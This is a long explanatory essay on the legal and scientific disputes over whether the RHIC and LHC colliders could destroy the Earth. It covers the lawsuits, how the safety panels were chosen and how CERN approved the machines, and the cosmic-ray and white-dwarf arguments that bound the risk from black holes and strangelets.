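# The Large Hadron Collider safety disputes as a precedent for authorizing tiny risks to the whole world

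## What was feared at the colliders, and how it came to court

The Large Hadron Collider, or LHC, is the most powerful particle accelerator in the world. It fills a ring-shaped tunnel, 27 kilometres around, under the French-Swiss border near Geneva. CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, built it and first switched it on in September 2008. A few private citizens asked courts in the United States and Europe to stop it because they feared that its collisions might destroy the Earth. Physicists had looked for a danger more than once and found none, and no court stopped the machine. A similar but smaller dispute in 1999 and 2000 concerned the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, or RHIC, at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, New York.

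### The machine and its purpose

A collider drives two beams of particles in opposite directions, almost at the speed of light, and lets them cross inside a detector. When two particles hit head-on, part of their energy turns into new particles, and the detector records what flies out. Heavier particles take more energy to make, so physicists looking for something new generally want a higher-energy machine.

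They measure that energy in electronvolts. One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing a gap of one volt, and a teraelectronvolt, or TeV, is a trillion of them. Even a TeV is very little energy by everyday standards. CERN's public web page *The safety of the LHC* compares the energy of one LHC proton to that of a mosquito in flight, though the mosquito's energy is spread over an enormous number of atoms.

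The law professor Eric Johnson explains in *The Black Hole Case*, a 2009 article on the affair, that CERN designed the LHC to give each proton 7 TeV. A head-on collision between two protons would supply 14 TeV, seven times the maximum at the nearest rival, the Tevatron near Chicago. For part of the time the LHC collides lead nuclei instead, at a design energy 28 times that of RHIC.

The Large Hadron Collider's builders hoped above all to find the Higgs boson, a particle that theorists had predicted decades earlier to explain why other particles have mass. They also wanted to look for dark matter, which astronomers infer but cannot see, and for hidden dimensions of space. Johnson says bluntly that the project had no practical aim. The benefit was knowledge of nature, which is hard to weigh against even a minute chance of killing everyone.

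CERN is a treaty organization, and in 2008 it had 20 member states, all of them European. The United States was only an observer, but it had paid part of the collider's cost. Legal Planet's *Can NEPA save the world?* (2009) puts the US share at $531 million out of more than $5 billion. The American lawsuit would depend on that contribution.

### What the critics feared

The critics' best-known fear concerned black holes, regions where gravity is so strong that not even light can escape. The familiar ones form when very large stars collapse. A microscopic black hole made in a particle collision would hold only the mass and energy that the collision supplied. Under the standard theory of gravity, the LHC is far too weak to make one. But some theorists have proposed that space has extra dimensions and that gravity is much stronger at very short distances than it appears to be. If they are right,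 the LHC might make microscopic black holes in large numbers.

Most physicists expect a microscopic black hole to decay at once. The worry was that one might survive, come to rest inside the Earth and grow. Even then, Johnson explains, it would not destroy the Earth quickly, because it would start out so much smaller than an atom that it would drift through solid rock and rarely meet anything to absorb.

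Strangelets were the other main fear. The protons and neutrons in ordinary nuclei are made of two kinds of quark, called up and down. Physicists have speculated about "strange matter", which would contain almost equal numbers of up, down and strange quarks. A strangelet is a hypothetical tiny lump of it. CERN notes that, according to most theoretical work, a strangelet would change into ordinary matter within a billionth of a second. The critics feared a stable one, which might convert each nucleus it touched and keep growing until the whole Earth was a dense, inert ball about a hundred metres across. This fear concerns collisions of heavy nuclei, gold at RHIC and lead at the LHC, while the black-hole fear at the LHC concerns collisions of protons.

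Two further scenarios played a smaller part. Ordinary magnets have both a north and a south pole. A magnetic monopole would be a particle with only one, and in some speculative theories it could make protons decay, so that it would eat its way through ordinary matter. The last scenario, decay of the vacuum, is the most extreme. Physicists treat empty space as something with a structure of its own, and since the early 1980s some have asked whether that structure is really the most stable one possible. If it is not, a violent enough collision might tip a small region into a more stable state, a "vacuum bubble". Such an event would put an end to the universe as we know it, and the Earth with it. (Johnson records a fifth fear, that the helium coolant in the magnets might explode, but that would have wrecked only a piece of Switzerland and France.)

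Physicists answer all four with the cosmic-ray argument, which is that collider collisions are safe because more energetic ones have happened in nature for billions of years without visible harm. Cosmic rays are particles from outer space, some with far more energy than the LHC can supply. They constantly strike the Earth's atmosphere, the Moon, the Sun and every other star. By CERN's count, the Earth has already been through about a million LHC experiments' worth of such collisions. CERN acknowledges that the argument has a weakness, because whatever a cosmic ray creates tends to fly off at great speed, whereas a particle created in a collider may move slowly enough to stay on Earth.

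### From a letters page to the courts

In March 1999 *Scientific American* ran an article about RHIC, which was then getting ready to start. Wong recalls in *The Safety of Strangelets* that many worried readers wrote in. The editors printed one of the letters, from Walter Wagner, in the July issue. The magazine later described Wagner as a retired radiation safety officer, and he went on to sue over both colliders.

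In *Dangerous Ion Colliding Experiment?* (July 1999), Gordon Smith sent a physics mailing list copies of Wagner's letter and the reply to it. Wagner reasoned that a strong enough collision might create a miniature black hole, which would sink to the centre of the Earth and consume the planet within minutes. His calculations put RHIC below the energy required, but he wrote that they might be wrong and that he wanted to know whether the collider was "for certain below the threshold".

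Frank Wilczek, a physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton who later won a Nobel Prize, answered that it was. RHIC came nowhere near the densities needed for strong gravity, and cosmic rays had always produced more energetic collisions. He then publicly raised a danger that Wagner had not mentioned, writing that there was a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that RHIC might produce strangelets, and that one might be concerned about an "ice-9"-type transition. Ice-nine is a substance in a Kurt Vonnegut novel that freezes all the water it touches. Wilczek called that disaster implausible as well. Later accounts have muddled the exchange. *Law and the end of the world* (Cartlidge, 2010) attributes the strangelet worry to Wagner, but his printed letter discusses only black holes.

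On 18 July the *Sunday Times* of London followed with the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, replied the next day with a press release saying there was "no chance" of disaster. According to Physics World's *Newspaper heightens collider fears* (1999), emails, calls and letters reached the laboratory from as far away as India and Australia. Marburger also appointed a committee of physicists to examine the disaster scenarios. Its report, dated 28 September 1999, ten weeks after the press release, was the first of the safety reviews, the written scientific assessments of whether a collider could cause a global disaster. The committee's chair, Robert Jaffe, said in Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Statement on Committee Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at Brookhaven Lab's RHIC* (1999) that there were "no credible mechanisms" for a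 catastrophe. Three theorists at CERN reached the same conclusion about strangelets in a separate paper that autumn.

According to Cartlidge, Wagner had already filed his first lawsuit, in California, in May 1999, before his letter appeared in print. It failed because the laboratory was in New York, outside the Californian court's jurisdiction. A second suit, filed in New York in 2000, failed because the first was still under way. Brookhaven National Laboratory (2000) reported in its staff bulletin that by mid-June 2000 one of RHIC's detectors had recorded several hundred collisions in a single night.

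The 1999 committee had dismissed black holes because RHIC had far too little energy to make them, and had said the same of any accelerator in the foreseeable future. But in 2001 Steven Giddings, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, calculated that the LHC might make a black hole every second if space has extra dimensions. CERN's director-general, Luciano Maiani, then set up a panel to examine the new collider's safety. In 2003 the panel accepted that on such theories the LHC would produce black holes, but judged them harmless because they would evaporate at once. In 2004 two physicists, William Unruh and Ralf Schützhold, wrote that whether real black holes evaporate "remains an open question". Wagner used the paper, though Unruh said after it came out that critics of the LHC had missed his point, since physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate.

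So in 2007 CERN convened the LHC Safety Assessment Group. Two of its members, both CERN theorists, recur throughout the dispute. John Ellis became the laboratory's chief spokesman on the subject, and Michelangelo Mangano worked with Giddings on a long technical paper about what would happen if microscopic black holes did not evaporate. The group relied on that paper when it reported in June 2008 that the LHC posed no danger.

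By then the lawsuits had begun. In March 2008 Wagner and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer who described himself as a researcher in "Time Theory", sued in federal court in Hawaii without a lawyer. *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, 2008) lists several federal agencies and CERN as defendants. The two men argued that the American contribution obliged the government to prepare an environmental impact statement under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires such a study before a major federal action.

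Otto Rössler of the University of Tübingen may have been behind the European cases. Ellis named him as the driving force of the opposition in Switzerland and Germany. Rössler had trained in medicine and made his name in chaos theory, the study of systems in which tiny differences grow large. He calculated that a black hole from the LHC might consume the Earth a little more than five years after the first full-energy collisions. Two gravity specialists replied on CERN's behalf that he had misunderstood general relativity.

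Johnson's court papers describe three legal challenges in Europe. A plaintiff named Schröter sued CERN in Zürich in June 2008. In Germany, Schröter also tried to make the federal government use its membership of CERN to prevent the collider from running at full power. Another plaintiff, Goritschnig, brought a case against Austria to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg and asked for an emergency order. The court refused the order in August in a short email that gave no reasons. Cartlidge reported in February 2010 that none of the suits had led to a ruling on whether the collider was dangerous.

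### Switch-on, breakdown and the years since

The LHC started up on 10 September 2008 and ran for nine days. Before any particles had collided, a faulty electrical connection caused an arc that punctured the helium enclosure, and the escaping helium tore part of the machine from its anchors in the concrete floor. The collider was still shut down when Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the Hawaii suit for lack of jurisdiction on 26 September. Wagner appealed and lost. The Ninth Circuit held in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) that speculative fear of future harm gave him no right to sue.

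Repairs took more than a year. Collisions began late in 2009 and within weeks reached 2.36 TeV, a record at the time. CERN planned to run the collider at no more than half its design energy at first. On 4 July 2012 the teams at two of the detectors announced that they had found the Higgs boson. The machine ran for three long periods before CERN switched it off on 29 June 2026 for a rebuild. According to CERN's *The disconnection of the LHC has begun*, crews have been dismantling the sections on either side of the two largest experiments since 7 September 2026. The upgraded collider should start in 2030, with a collision rate up to ten times that of the original design.

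Ellis told CERN staff in August 2008 that the best answer to the critics was to get the LHC working, and that within a few weeks everyone would know the safety group was right. Johnson objects that starting the machine could not show this, and he seems to be right on this point. Even the black hole Rössler feared would have needed years to become a threat, and one that grew more slowly would give no sign for much longer. The LHC's uneventful running since 2009 is evidence against a fast disaster, but the case against a very slow one still rests on cosmic rays, which is where Ellis himself rests it.

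A few days after the Hawaii suit was filed, Overbye (2008), in *Asking a Judge to Save the World, and Maybe a Whole Lot More*, wrote that the suit sounded bizarre but touched on a serious issue: how to estimate the risk of a new kind of experiment, and "who gets to decide" whether to go ahead. No regulator anywhere had the power to set a worldwide safety standard for accelerators. Laboratory directors ordered the safety reviews themselves, after the public had begun to ask about safety. Johnson expected courts to face the problem again with other technologies, including artificially intelligent machines. The disputes raise the question of who may accept a very small chance of destroying everyone, and by what procedure.

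## Choosing the reviewers and the body that gives permission

Three panels, all made up entirely of physicists, judged whether the colliders might destroy the Earth. The director of Brookhaven picked the first panel, and the management of CERN picked the other two. None of the panels had the power to permit or forbid a collider. The US Department of Energy approved RHIC and a council of European governments approved the LHC, in both cases before the reviewers reported.

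### The three panels

John Marburger convened the Brookhaven committee in July 1999. Its members were Wit Busza and Robert Jaffe of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Jack Sandweiss of Yale, and Frank Wilczek, who had brought up strangelets in the first place. None of them worked at Brookhaven. But *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Busza, Jaffe and colleagues, 1999) acknowledges in its footnotes that the Department of Energy, which had paid for the collider, also funded part of all four members' research.

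Marburger asked the four "to reduce to a single comprehensive report the arguments that address the safety" of each scenario, which reads like a request to compile arguments that others had already made. They had to do more than that, because as far as they knew nobody had studied in detail what catastrophe a strangelet might cause. They mention conversations and letters with colleagues, including the theorists who were writing a separate paper on strangelets, but no formal check by anyone else.

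The committee reported on 28 September, more than eight months before RHIC's detectors were recording collisions in any number but after the collider had received formal permission to operate. A test run of the two rings, which followed an ordinary review of environmental and safety matters, lasted from 24 June to 16 August. On 20 August, Brookhaven National Laboratory told its staff that Martha Krebs of the Department of Energy had signed the paper that turned RHIC from a construction project into an operating facility. The committee's finding therefore cannot have been a condition of her signature. If the committee's four members had found a danger, somebody would have had to withdraw a permission the laboratory already held.

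CERN's first panel, the LHC Safety Study Group, had looser ties to the management that appointed it than its successor did. *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2003) lists six affiliations: a French atomic-energy laboratory at Saclay, the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, the universities of Aarhus, Oxford and Heidelberg, and CERN, which is listed for only one member. The panel reported five years before the LHC's first beam, the longest lead of any of the reviews, but more than eight years after CERN's member states had approved the machine.

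CERN published the study in its own series of reports and presented it to those states. Lübbert (2008), in *Das LHC-Projekt am CERN*, a briefing for members of the Bundestag, the German parliament, notes that only experts could follow the study's many formulas. Critics had also focused on the known weak point of the cosmic-ray argument, the difference in speed. Lübbert thinks these two complaints probably led CERN to order a second report, this time with a summary for the public.

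CERN turned mainly to its own staff for that report. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) lists John Ellis, Gian Giudice, Michelangelo Mangano and Urs Wiedemann under CERN's theory division. The fifth author, Igor Tkachev, worked at the Institute for Nuclear Research of the Russian Academy of Sciences in Moscow. CERN (2008), in a press release on 5 September 2008, also counted the University of California, Santa Barbara, among the authors' institutions. This must refer to Steven Giddings, who wrote the black-hole paper with Mangano but is not an author of the review.

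The management had asked the five to review and update the 2003 arguments. They considered every speculative scenario in the scientific literature that might bear on safety. This was a reasonable limit, but it left out any danger that nobody had yet written a paper about.

The 2008 review got far more checking than the earlier ones seem to have had. CERN had promised it for the spring, and when Lübbert asked why it was late, CERN replied in May that outside experts were testing every statement in the draft. The review came out in June, and a peer-reviewed physics journal published it on 5 September, five days before the first beam entered the machine.

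The President of the CERN Council, where the member states meet, also asked the laboratory's Scientific Policy Committee for an independent opinion. Five committee members formed a panel: Peter Braun-Munzinger, Matteo Cavalli-Sforza, Gerard 't Hooft (a Nobel laureate), Bryan Webber and Fabio Zwirner. They read the review and the black-hole paper behind it, and wrote in the committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* that they "fully endorse" the conclusion that there was no basis for concern. All 20 members of the committee agreed.

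CERN described the committee's members as external scientists, which seems fair in the sense that they were not on its payroll. But the committee exists to advise on CERN's research. Under CERN's *Scientific Policy Committee Revised Terms of Reference* (2008), which were to take effect in January 2009, its first duty is to recommend priorities for the research programme. The committee nominates its own new members by secret ballot for the Council to appoint, and the chairs of the committees that oversee CERN's experiments are automatically members. The rules in force in June 2008 dated from 1995 and may have differed. In the same week that it cleared the LHC, the committee set up a seven-member panel to report on what physicists could discover with an upgraded version. These ties are no reason to think the committee's opinion was wrong, but they do mean that the journals' anonymous referees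 were probably the only checkers whom CERN had no hand in choosing.

### The power to proceed

The CERN Council had the power to approve the LHC. Under the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), the treaty that founded CERN, the Council sets policy, approves research programmes and appoints the Director-General, who runs the laboratory day to day. Each member state may send two delegates but has one vote, regardless of how much it pays. Most decisions need only a simple majority of the states that vote, but a new programme needs the support of two-thirds of all member states. Lübbert adds that one delegate represents the government and the other the country's scientists, so the people who wanted a collider had a voice in every delegation.

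When the Council approved the LHC in 1994, governments were focused on the cost. In April, the Council declared that it wanted the project and its financing to go through "by general consensus" (CERN, 1994). It did not reach consensus in June, when 17 of the 19 member states voted in favour, although five of them still had to refer the matter to their governments (CERN, 1994). Germany and Britain were not ready to vote. A British minister told Parliament that the two countries were waiting for an agreement on money, particularly on whether France and Switzerland should pay extra as hosts (Hansard, 1994).

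In December the hosts committed to voluntary contributions and the Council approved the machine by consensus. The terms that CERN (1994) announced cover inflation, national contributions and building the collider in two stages to save money. Unsurprisingly, they do not mention any danger to the world, since Giddings's calculation was still seven years away. Two governments had delayed the project by half a year because of its cost, and a government worried about safety could presumably have done the same if anyone had given it a reason in time.

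The second safety review reached the CERN Council on 19 June 2008, less than three months before start-up. The Council's official list of decisions, *Hundred and Forty-Seventh Session of Council* (2008), records that the delegates unanimously approved the previous year's accounts, new purchasing rules and a change to the rules on staff working hours, but "took note" of the finding that the LHC would not destroy the Earth. Councils usually take note of a report that calls for no decision, and a delegate with doubts could surely have asked for more. But the published decisions include no vote on whether the risk was acceptable or whether to switch the machine on.

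In effect, the management decided both that the LHC needed a review and that this one was enough. In June 2008, Director-General Robert Aymar said that the laboratory had now "fulfilled every safety and environmental evaluation necessary" (CERN, 2008). The Council's President, Torsten Åkesson, said that Aymar had been right to commission the assessment.

The Council met again eight days after the first beam. The CERN Council's *Hundred and Forty-Eighth Session of Council* (2008) lists an "Update on LHC safety" among the Director-General's items, along with recent visits by VIPs, and the delegates again took note. On the day before start-up, Straumann (2008), in *Report from CERN council*, had briefed Swiss particle physicists on the Council's business and listed black holes last among the "other items", below the pension fund. The order of items on a slide is weak evidence, but it is consistent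 with the rest.

National authorities had little say over the exotic risks. France and Switzerland have a special role in permits because CERN's installations are on their territory, but Lübbert explains that the environmental assessments under their laws can cover only conventional harms, such as air pollution, waste water, noise and construction traffic. The European Union had no authority over CERN, and no single government could give it orders, though Germany, which supplied about a fifth of the budget, had influence. Lübbert doubts that a law could usefully prescribe a test for exotic risks, since the next machine would probably raise different ones.

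Parliaments could withhold money. In 1993 the US Congress stopped the Superconducting Super Collider, a machine in Texas even larger than the LHC, after the builders had spent $2 billion. Lübbert attributed this mainly to rising costs and changing politics, and knew of no large research facility that environmental objections had ever stopped. In Germany that June, parliamentary scrutiny went little further than Lübbert's Bundestag briefing. Lübbert, a physicist by training, finished it ten days after the Council session and concluded that in all likelihood there was no real danger. The briefing had no official weight, even as a statement of the Bundestag's opinion.

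Only the member states had a vote. Russia, Japan, India, Israel and Turkey were observers, as was the United States, which had helped to pay for the collider. Under the CERN Council's *Council rules of procedure*, observer status is a right to attend meetings. That September, the American and Japanese representatives attended and offered their congratulations. More than nine-tenths of the world's people lived in countries without a vote, and most of those countries had no representative at the meetings. The convention was written to share out the cost and control of a physics laboratory. Giving votes to the states that join and pay makes sense for that purpose, but much less sense for a danger that would fall on everyone.

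### The charge of bias

In March 2010, days before CERN planned to collide protons at about three times the record energy, LHC-Kritik, a network of critics of the collider, and several allied groups sent a request to the CERN Council's delegates and the member states' science ministers. They complained that everyone who wrote the 2008 review had an interest in seeing the LHC run. They also objected that all the reviewers were physicists, although modern guidelines for risk assessment call for risk experts and ethicists too. The groups' summary of the request is on the same blog page as Lifeboat News' *Why it is dangerous to build ever larger big bang machines* (2019).

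The critics wanted a neutral assessment by people from several disciplines before the machine went any further. They also wanted new experiments on cosmic rays, and no large jump in energy until someone had carefully analysed the results from the previous level. They submitted assessments by academics in risk assessment, law, ethics and statistics with their request. By their account, CERN responded only by repeating that everything was in order and that a Nobel laureate agreed.

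CERN had made a fuller case in September 2008. It pointed to the outside scientists on the 2003 panel and the Scientific Policy Committee, to peer review, and to the "irrefutable observational evidence" behind the argument. "Irrefutable" is a strong word, but the evidence seems to me the best part of the reply because it does not depend on anyone's good character. Other people measured the cosmic rays and the ages of the stars, and a hostile physicist could redo the calculations.

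The critics were right that four of the five authors were paid by CERN, the laboratory whose collider they were judging safe. Lübbert takes the complaint seriously but doubts that anyone could fully meet it. A few decades earlier, national laboratories such as DESY in Hamburg had competed with CERN, and nobody could easily have accused their staff of favouring it. Since then accelerators had grown so expensive that CERN had come close to a monopoly. It would be hard to find a physicist who was competent to judge the LHC but had never worked at CERN or published with someone who had. Any expert panel would therefore be open to the charge of bias to some degree. Lübbert adds that this does not make the charge justified, and sees no reason to question the reviewers' honesty.

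The case for insiders is also stronger than the critics allow, because established physicists, not Wagner, raised the two main fears, strangelets at RHIC and black holes at the LHC. A panel of disinterested lawyers and statisticians in 1999 might never have heard of strangelets or known what to ask about them.

But Lübbert's argument does not explain the panel of 2008. Having collaborated with CERN is a much weaker tie than working for it. Five of CERN's six reviewers in 2003 worked elsewhere, and it could have found outside reviewers again. Perhaps it wanted people who already knew the arguments well, and the Scientific Policy Committee's check did make up for some of the lost independence. Still, the committee's members advised CERN on its science, so a sceptical member of the public had to trust that they were impartial.

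The critics' other complaint, that the panel lacked other disciplines, seems stronger to me. CERN needed physicists to judge whether known physics allowed a disaster. It did not ask them how often confident scientific arguments turn out to be mistaken, or how small a chance of disaster would be small enough, and particle theorists have no special authority on either question. An expert on those questions could have sat on the panel without needing to follow every calculation. Lübbert thought parliamentary technology-assessment offices might coordinate an outside panel, if anyone wanted one.

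The critics were not neutral either. They already opposed running the LHC under the conditions at the time, and some of their demands would have been hard to ever satisfy. If they had chosen the panel, the LHC's supporters would have raised the same objection.

The same arguments will return with future colliders. The upgrade now under way at the LHC raises the number of collisions far more than their energy, so it mostly reduces the very large margin by which natural collisions outnumber artificial ones. The safety case for a much more energetic collider is less complete. The five members of the Scientific Policy Committee wrote in 2008 that natural collisions rule out a vacuum disaster at any future accelerator, but they were more careful about black holes. They called the argument from white dwarfs, a kind of dense dead star, "entirely valid for the LHC" but said it "would need further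 work" before anyone could extend it to much higher energies. A second argument, from neutron stars, would apply at higher energies, but it relied on properties of cosmic rays and neutrinos that still needed confirmation.

That caveat applies to the Future Circular Collider, a proposed ring of about 100 kilometres near Geneva, whose proton-colliding version would reach several times the LHC's energy. LHC-Kritik's members were already objecting to it in 2019. The collider would be a new programme under the convention, so two-thirds of the member states would have to approve it. If CERN had the safety review done first, the delegates could read it before they voted.

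## Putting a limit on the risk from black holes and strangelets

Reviewers could not measure the chance that a collider would destroy the Earth, so they looked for an upper bound, a figure that the probability cannot exceed if the argument behind it is sound. A bound of one in a million is not an estimate, because the true probability could still be zero, and the physicists who worked out these bounds thought it was zero or very close to it. For some dangers they gave no figure and argued instead that the dangerous object could not form, or that it would already have destroyed something astronomers can still see.

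### Counting nature's collisions

Ellis and colleagues began their 2008 review with a count of cosmic rays. A cosmic ray needs far more energy than an LHC proton to cause an equally violent collision, because it hits a stationary particle and most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. The energy left for making new particles is √(2Em), where E is the cosmic ray's energy and m is the mass of a proton expressed as energy, about 10⁹ electronvolts. A cosmic ray of 10¹⁷ electronvolts therefore leaves about 14 TeV, the LHC's design energy.

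Cosmic rays energetic enough to match the LHC's collisions arrive at a rate of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ per square centimetre per second, or one per square centimetre about every 600,000 years. The Earth has a surface of 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres and is 4.5 billion years old. Multiplying the three figures gives more than 3 × 10²² collisions. Each of the LHC's two main detectors was expecting about 10¹⁷ over its planned life, so the Earth has already undergone the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes. (CERN's public web page gives the figure as a million.) The Sun, with 10,000 times the Earth's surface, has undergone the equivalent of about a billion. Across the visible universe, the equivalent of about 3 × 10¹³ LHC programmes takes place every second.

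This count treats every cosmic ray as a single proton, but some are heavier nuclei, which divide their energy among their protons and neutrons. Ellis and colleagues say in a note that if every cosmic ray were a nucleus with A protons and neutrons, the total would fall by a factor of about A. For iron, A is 56, which would still leave the Earth with the equivalent of roughly 2,000 LHC programmes.

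### The difference in speed

Critics had noticed the count's real weakness after the 2003 report. A particle made by a cosmic ray keeps moving, whereas one made in a head-on collision may be left almost at rest. Giddings and Mangano (2008) calculated in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* that a black hole of 14 TeV, the heaviest the LHC could conceivably make, would leave a cosmic-ray collision with more than 7,000 times its rest energy. It would cross the Earth in less than a twentieth of a second. If it hardly interacted with rock, it would come out the other side, so the Earth's survival would be no evidence that a slow one is harmless.

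Most black holes from the LHC would escape the Earth too. When two protons collide, the quarks that hit each other rarely have equal energies, so a black hole they produced would usually be moving faster than the 11 kilometres a second needed to escape. But a few might be slow enough to stay, and Giddings and Mangano assumed that some would.

The difference in speed does not matter for a vacuum bubble, which would spread at the speed of light however fast the debris was moving. Piet Hut and Martin Rees made the relevant count in 1983, and Busza and colleagues updated it for RHIC. About 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energy have happened in the part of the universe from which a bubble could have reached us by now. This bounds the risk over RHIC's whole life at 2 × 10⁻³⁶. Gold nuclei are much rarer in cosmic rays, and for them the bound is 2 × 10⁻²⁶. (Whether our own survival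 is fair evidence here is a separate question, since nobody could have observed the alternative.)

The risk from magnetic monopoles is also easy to limit. Their large magnetic charge would slow them quickly in matter, so the Earth would have stopped any that cosmic rays had made, and the Earth has survived. Monopoles that might destroy protons should weigh tens of billions of times more than any particle the LHC could produce. CERN's 2003 panel considered a lighter version anyway and calculated that it would destroy about a microgram of matter before it left the Earth.

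### Why a black hole should not form or last

In Einstein's theory of gravity, an object becomes a black hole when the quantity 2GM/Rc² reaches 1, where M is the object's mass, R its size, G the constant that sets the strength of gravity, and c the speed of light. Busza and colleagues calculated this quantity for RHIC and got 10⁻²², even though they assumed, unrealistically, that all the energy of a collision was squeezed into the smallest possible space. The LHC's collisions have more energy, but the quantity is still far below 1. Only theories with extra dimensions allow the LHC to make black holes.

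Those black holes should then decay. Stephen Hawking argued in the 1970s that pairs of particles constantly form at a black hole's edge, and that sometimes one falls in while its partner escapes and carries energy away. For a black hole as light as the LHC's, Giddings and Mangano put the natural timescale for decay at about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Nobody has observed this radiation from a real black hole. Giddings and Mangano concede that Hawking's original derivation used assumptions that appear invalid, though physicists have since reached the same result by several methods that avoid them.

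A simpler argument does not rely on Hawking's calculation. In quantum theory, a heavy object will decay into lighter ones unless some conserved quantity, such as electric charge, prevents it. Ordinary particles can carry away all the conserved quantities of a black hole made from two quarks, so it should be able to decay into the sort of particles that made it, about as readily as it formed.

Even if such a black hole did not decay, it would probably start out with an electric charge, because quarks are charged. Physicists know very well how matter slows a charged particle, whatever the particle is made of. A fast particle with one unit of charge loses at least a billion electronvolts for every metre of the Earth it crosses. Giddings and Mangano found that the Earth would stop charged black holes of up to about 7 TeV, and that the Sun would stop those of well over 100 TeV. So although black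 holes made by cosmic rays would move faster than those made by the collider, billions of charged ones would have collected inside the Earth and the Sun by now, with no visible effect.

A black hole might conceivably lose its charge and stay stable. A strong electric field can create pairs of particles out of empty space, and one particle from each pair would cancel some of the charge. But this process, the Schwinger mechanism, depends on much the same quantum physics as Hawking radiation, so the Schwinger mechanism would have to work while Hawking radiation failed. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which that happens, but they did not think existing knowledge strictly excluded it.

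### A neutral black hole that lasts

Most of their nearly hundred-page paper is about that one remaining case. Johnson reports that Giddings took it on because his 2001 paper had raised so many questions, and that Mangano then volunteered to help.

They planned to work out how fast such a black hole could grow inside the Earth and inside a much denser star. Wherever they were unsure, they chose the value that was worse for their own case, which meant assuming the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in the star.

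The answer depends heavily on the number of dimensions. Ordinary space and time have four in total. Any extra ones would be curled up so small that nobody has noticed them, and gravity would be unusually strong only at distances up to a few times their size. If there are few extra dimensions, they must be fairly large to make gravity as weak as it is in everyday life. With two extra dimensions (six in all), each would be about half a millimetre across. With four extra, they would be smaller than an atom, and the black hole's strong pull would barely reach from one atom to the next.

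A black hole moving through rock captures whatever comes within a radius r, so it gains mass at the rate πr²ρv, where ρ is the rock's density and v is the black hole's speed. At first r is tiny, because the black hole has to tear each nucleus away from the electrons that hold it in place. Once r is larger than an atom, many atoms fall in together, and the flow is limited mainly by how easily the material can be compressed. Giddings and Mangano assumed that the black hole swallowed every nucleus it caught. They also treated the inside of the Earth as a fluid with no viscosity, although real rock would slow the black hole's growth.

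| Dimensions of space and time | Fastest possible growth in the Earth | Time needed to consume a dense star |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (extra dimension as large as experiments allow) | hundreds of thousands of years | white dwarf: a few thousand years at most |
| 6 | tens of thousands of years | white dwarf: a few thousand years at most |
| 7 | 6 to more than 80 billion years | white dwarf: up to 80 million years |
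| 8 to 11 | about 100 billion years | neutron star: up to about 10 million years |

The Sun has about five billion years left, and the Earth will not outlast it. With seven or more dimensions, the black hole therefore grows too slowly to matter. With eight or more, it would weigh about 100,000 tonnes after five billion years and give off at most 300 kilowatts, which is negligible for a planet.

In five or six dimensions, a black hole's growth could take only tens of thousands of years, which is very short for the Earth. Giddings and Mangano therefore needed evidence from white dwarfs, which pack about as much matter as the Sun into a ball the size of the Earth. They had to show that a white dwarf would stop a fast, neutral black hole, that cosmic rays would make enough of these black holes, and that astronomers know of white dwarfs old enough to serve as evidence.

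A neutral black hole slows down only by pulling on matter or absorbing it. Slowing down this way takes about three million kilometres at the density of the Earth, more than 200 times the Earth's diameter. At the density of a white dwarf's centre, it takes about a kilometre and a half. The heaviest and fastest black holes need a longer distance, so Giddings and Mangano added up the matter they would pass through. In six dimensions, a 14 TeV black hole has to pass through at most 6.5 × 10¹⁵ grams per square centimetre, and a white dwarf as heavy as the Sun has 13 × 10¹⁵ along a line through its centre. Less matter is needed in five dimensions. In seven, the heaviest black holes require a slightly heavier star, but those black holes would take tens of billions of years to grow in the Earth.

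To estimate the number of black holes, they assumed that all cosmic rays were iron nuclei, which makes the collisions less energetic, and counted only black holes produced by hits direct enough for the star to stop them. Even so, more than 5,000 would collect in ten million years, when one would be enough. Under an even more pessimistic assumption about how much of the collision's energy ends up in the black hole, more than 100 would collect in 50 million years.

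A strong magnetic field around a star makes an incoming cosmic ray radiate its energy away before it lands, so white dwarfs with strong fields are poor evidence. Giddings and Mangano list eight white dwarfs with weak fields and masses near or above the Sun's. One of them, WD 1236-495, has 1.1 times the Sun's mass and is at least a billion years old. Another seems to be 2.5 billion years old, though they note that a different measurement gives it a lower mass. The youngest are about 100 million years old, not far above the 80 million years in the table, but they are also heavy and dense, which shortens the time a black hole would need to consume them.

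Some theories do not fit the table because their extra dimensions are strongly curved. Giddings and Mangano therefore also stated the result in terms of the distance at which gravity returns to its ordinary strength. If that distance is below about 200 ångströms (an atom is an ångström or two across), a black hole would need billions of years to harm the Earth. If it is above about 15 ångströms, black holes would have destroyed the old white dwarfs. The two ranges overlap, so at least one argument covers every distance. At 200 ångströms, the Earth's guaranteed time is only about three billion years, less than the Sun has left, but the white dwarf argument covers that case too.

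The neutron-star argument is less secure. Neutron stars are dense enough to stop any of these black holes within a fraction of a millimetre, but their magnetic fields are at least hundreds of times stronger than those of the chosen white dwarfs. Giddings and Mangano therefore considered two routes that the field does not affect. Cosmic rays can hit a neutron star's binary companion and make neutral black holes there, and cosmic neutrinos, which are also neutral, can strike the neutron star directly. The binary argument weakens if few cosmic rays are protons, and in 2008 nobody had yet measured the flux of neutrinos at these energies. For eight or more dimensions, only neutron stars can be used, because white dwarfs cannot stop the heaviest black holes. But black holes would grow so slowly in that case that the argument for the Earth's safety does not depend on neutron stars.

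### A black hole that stops growing

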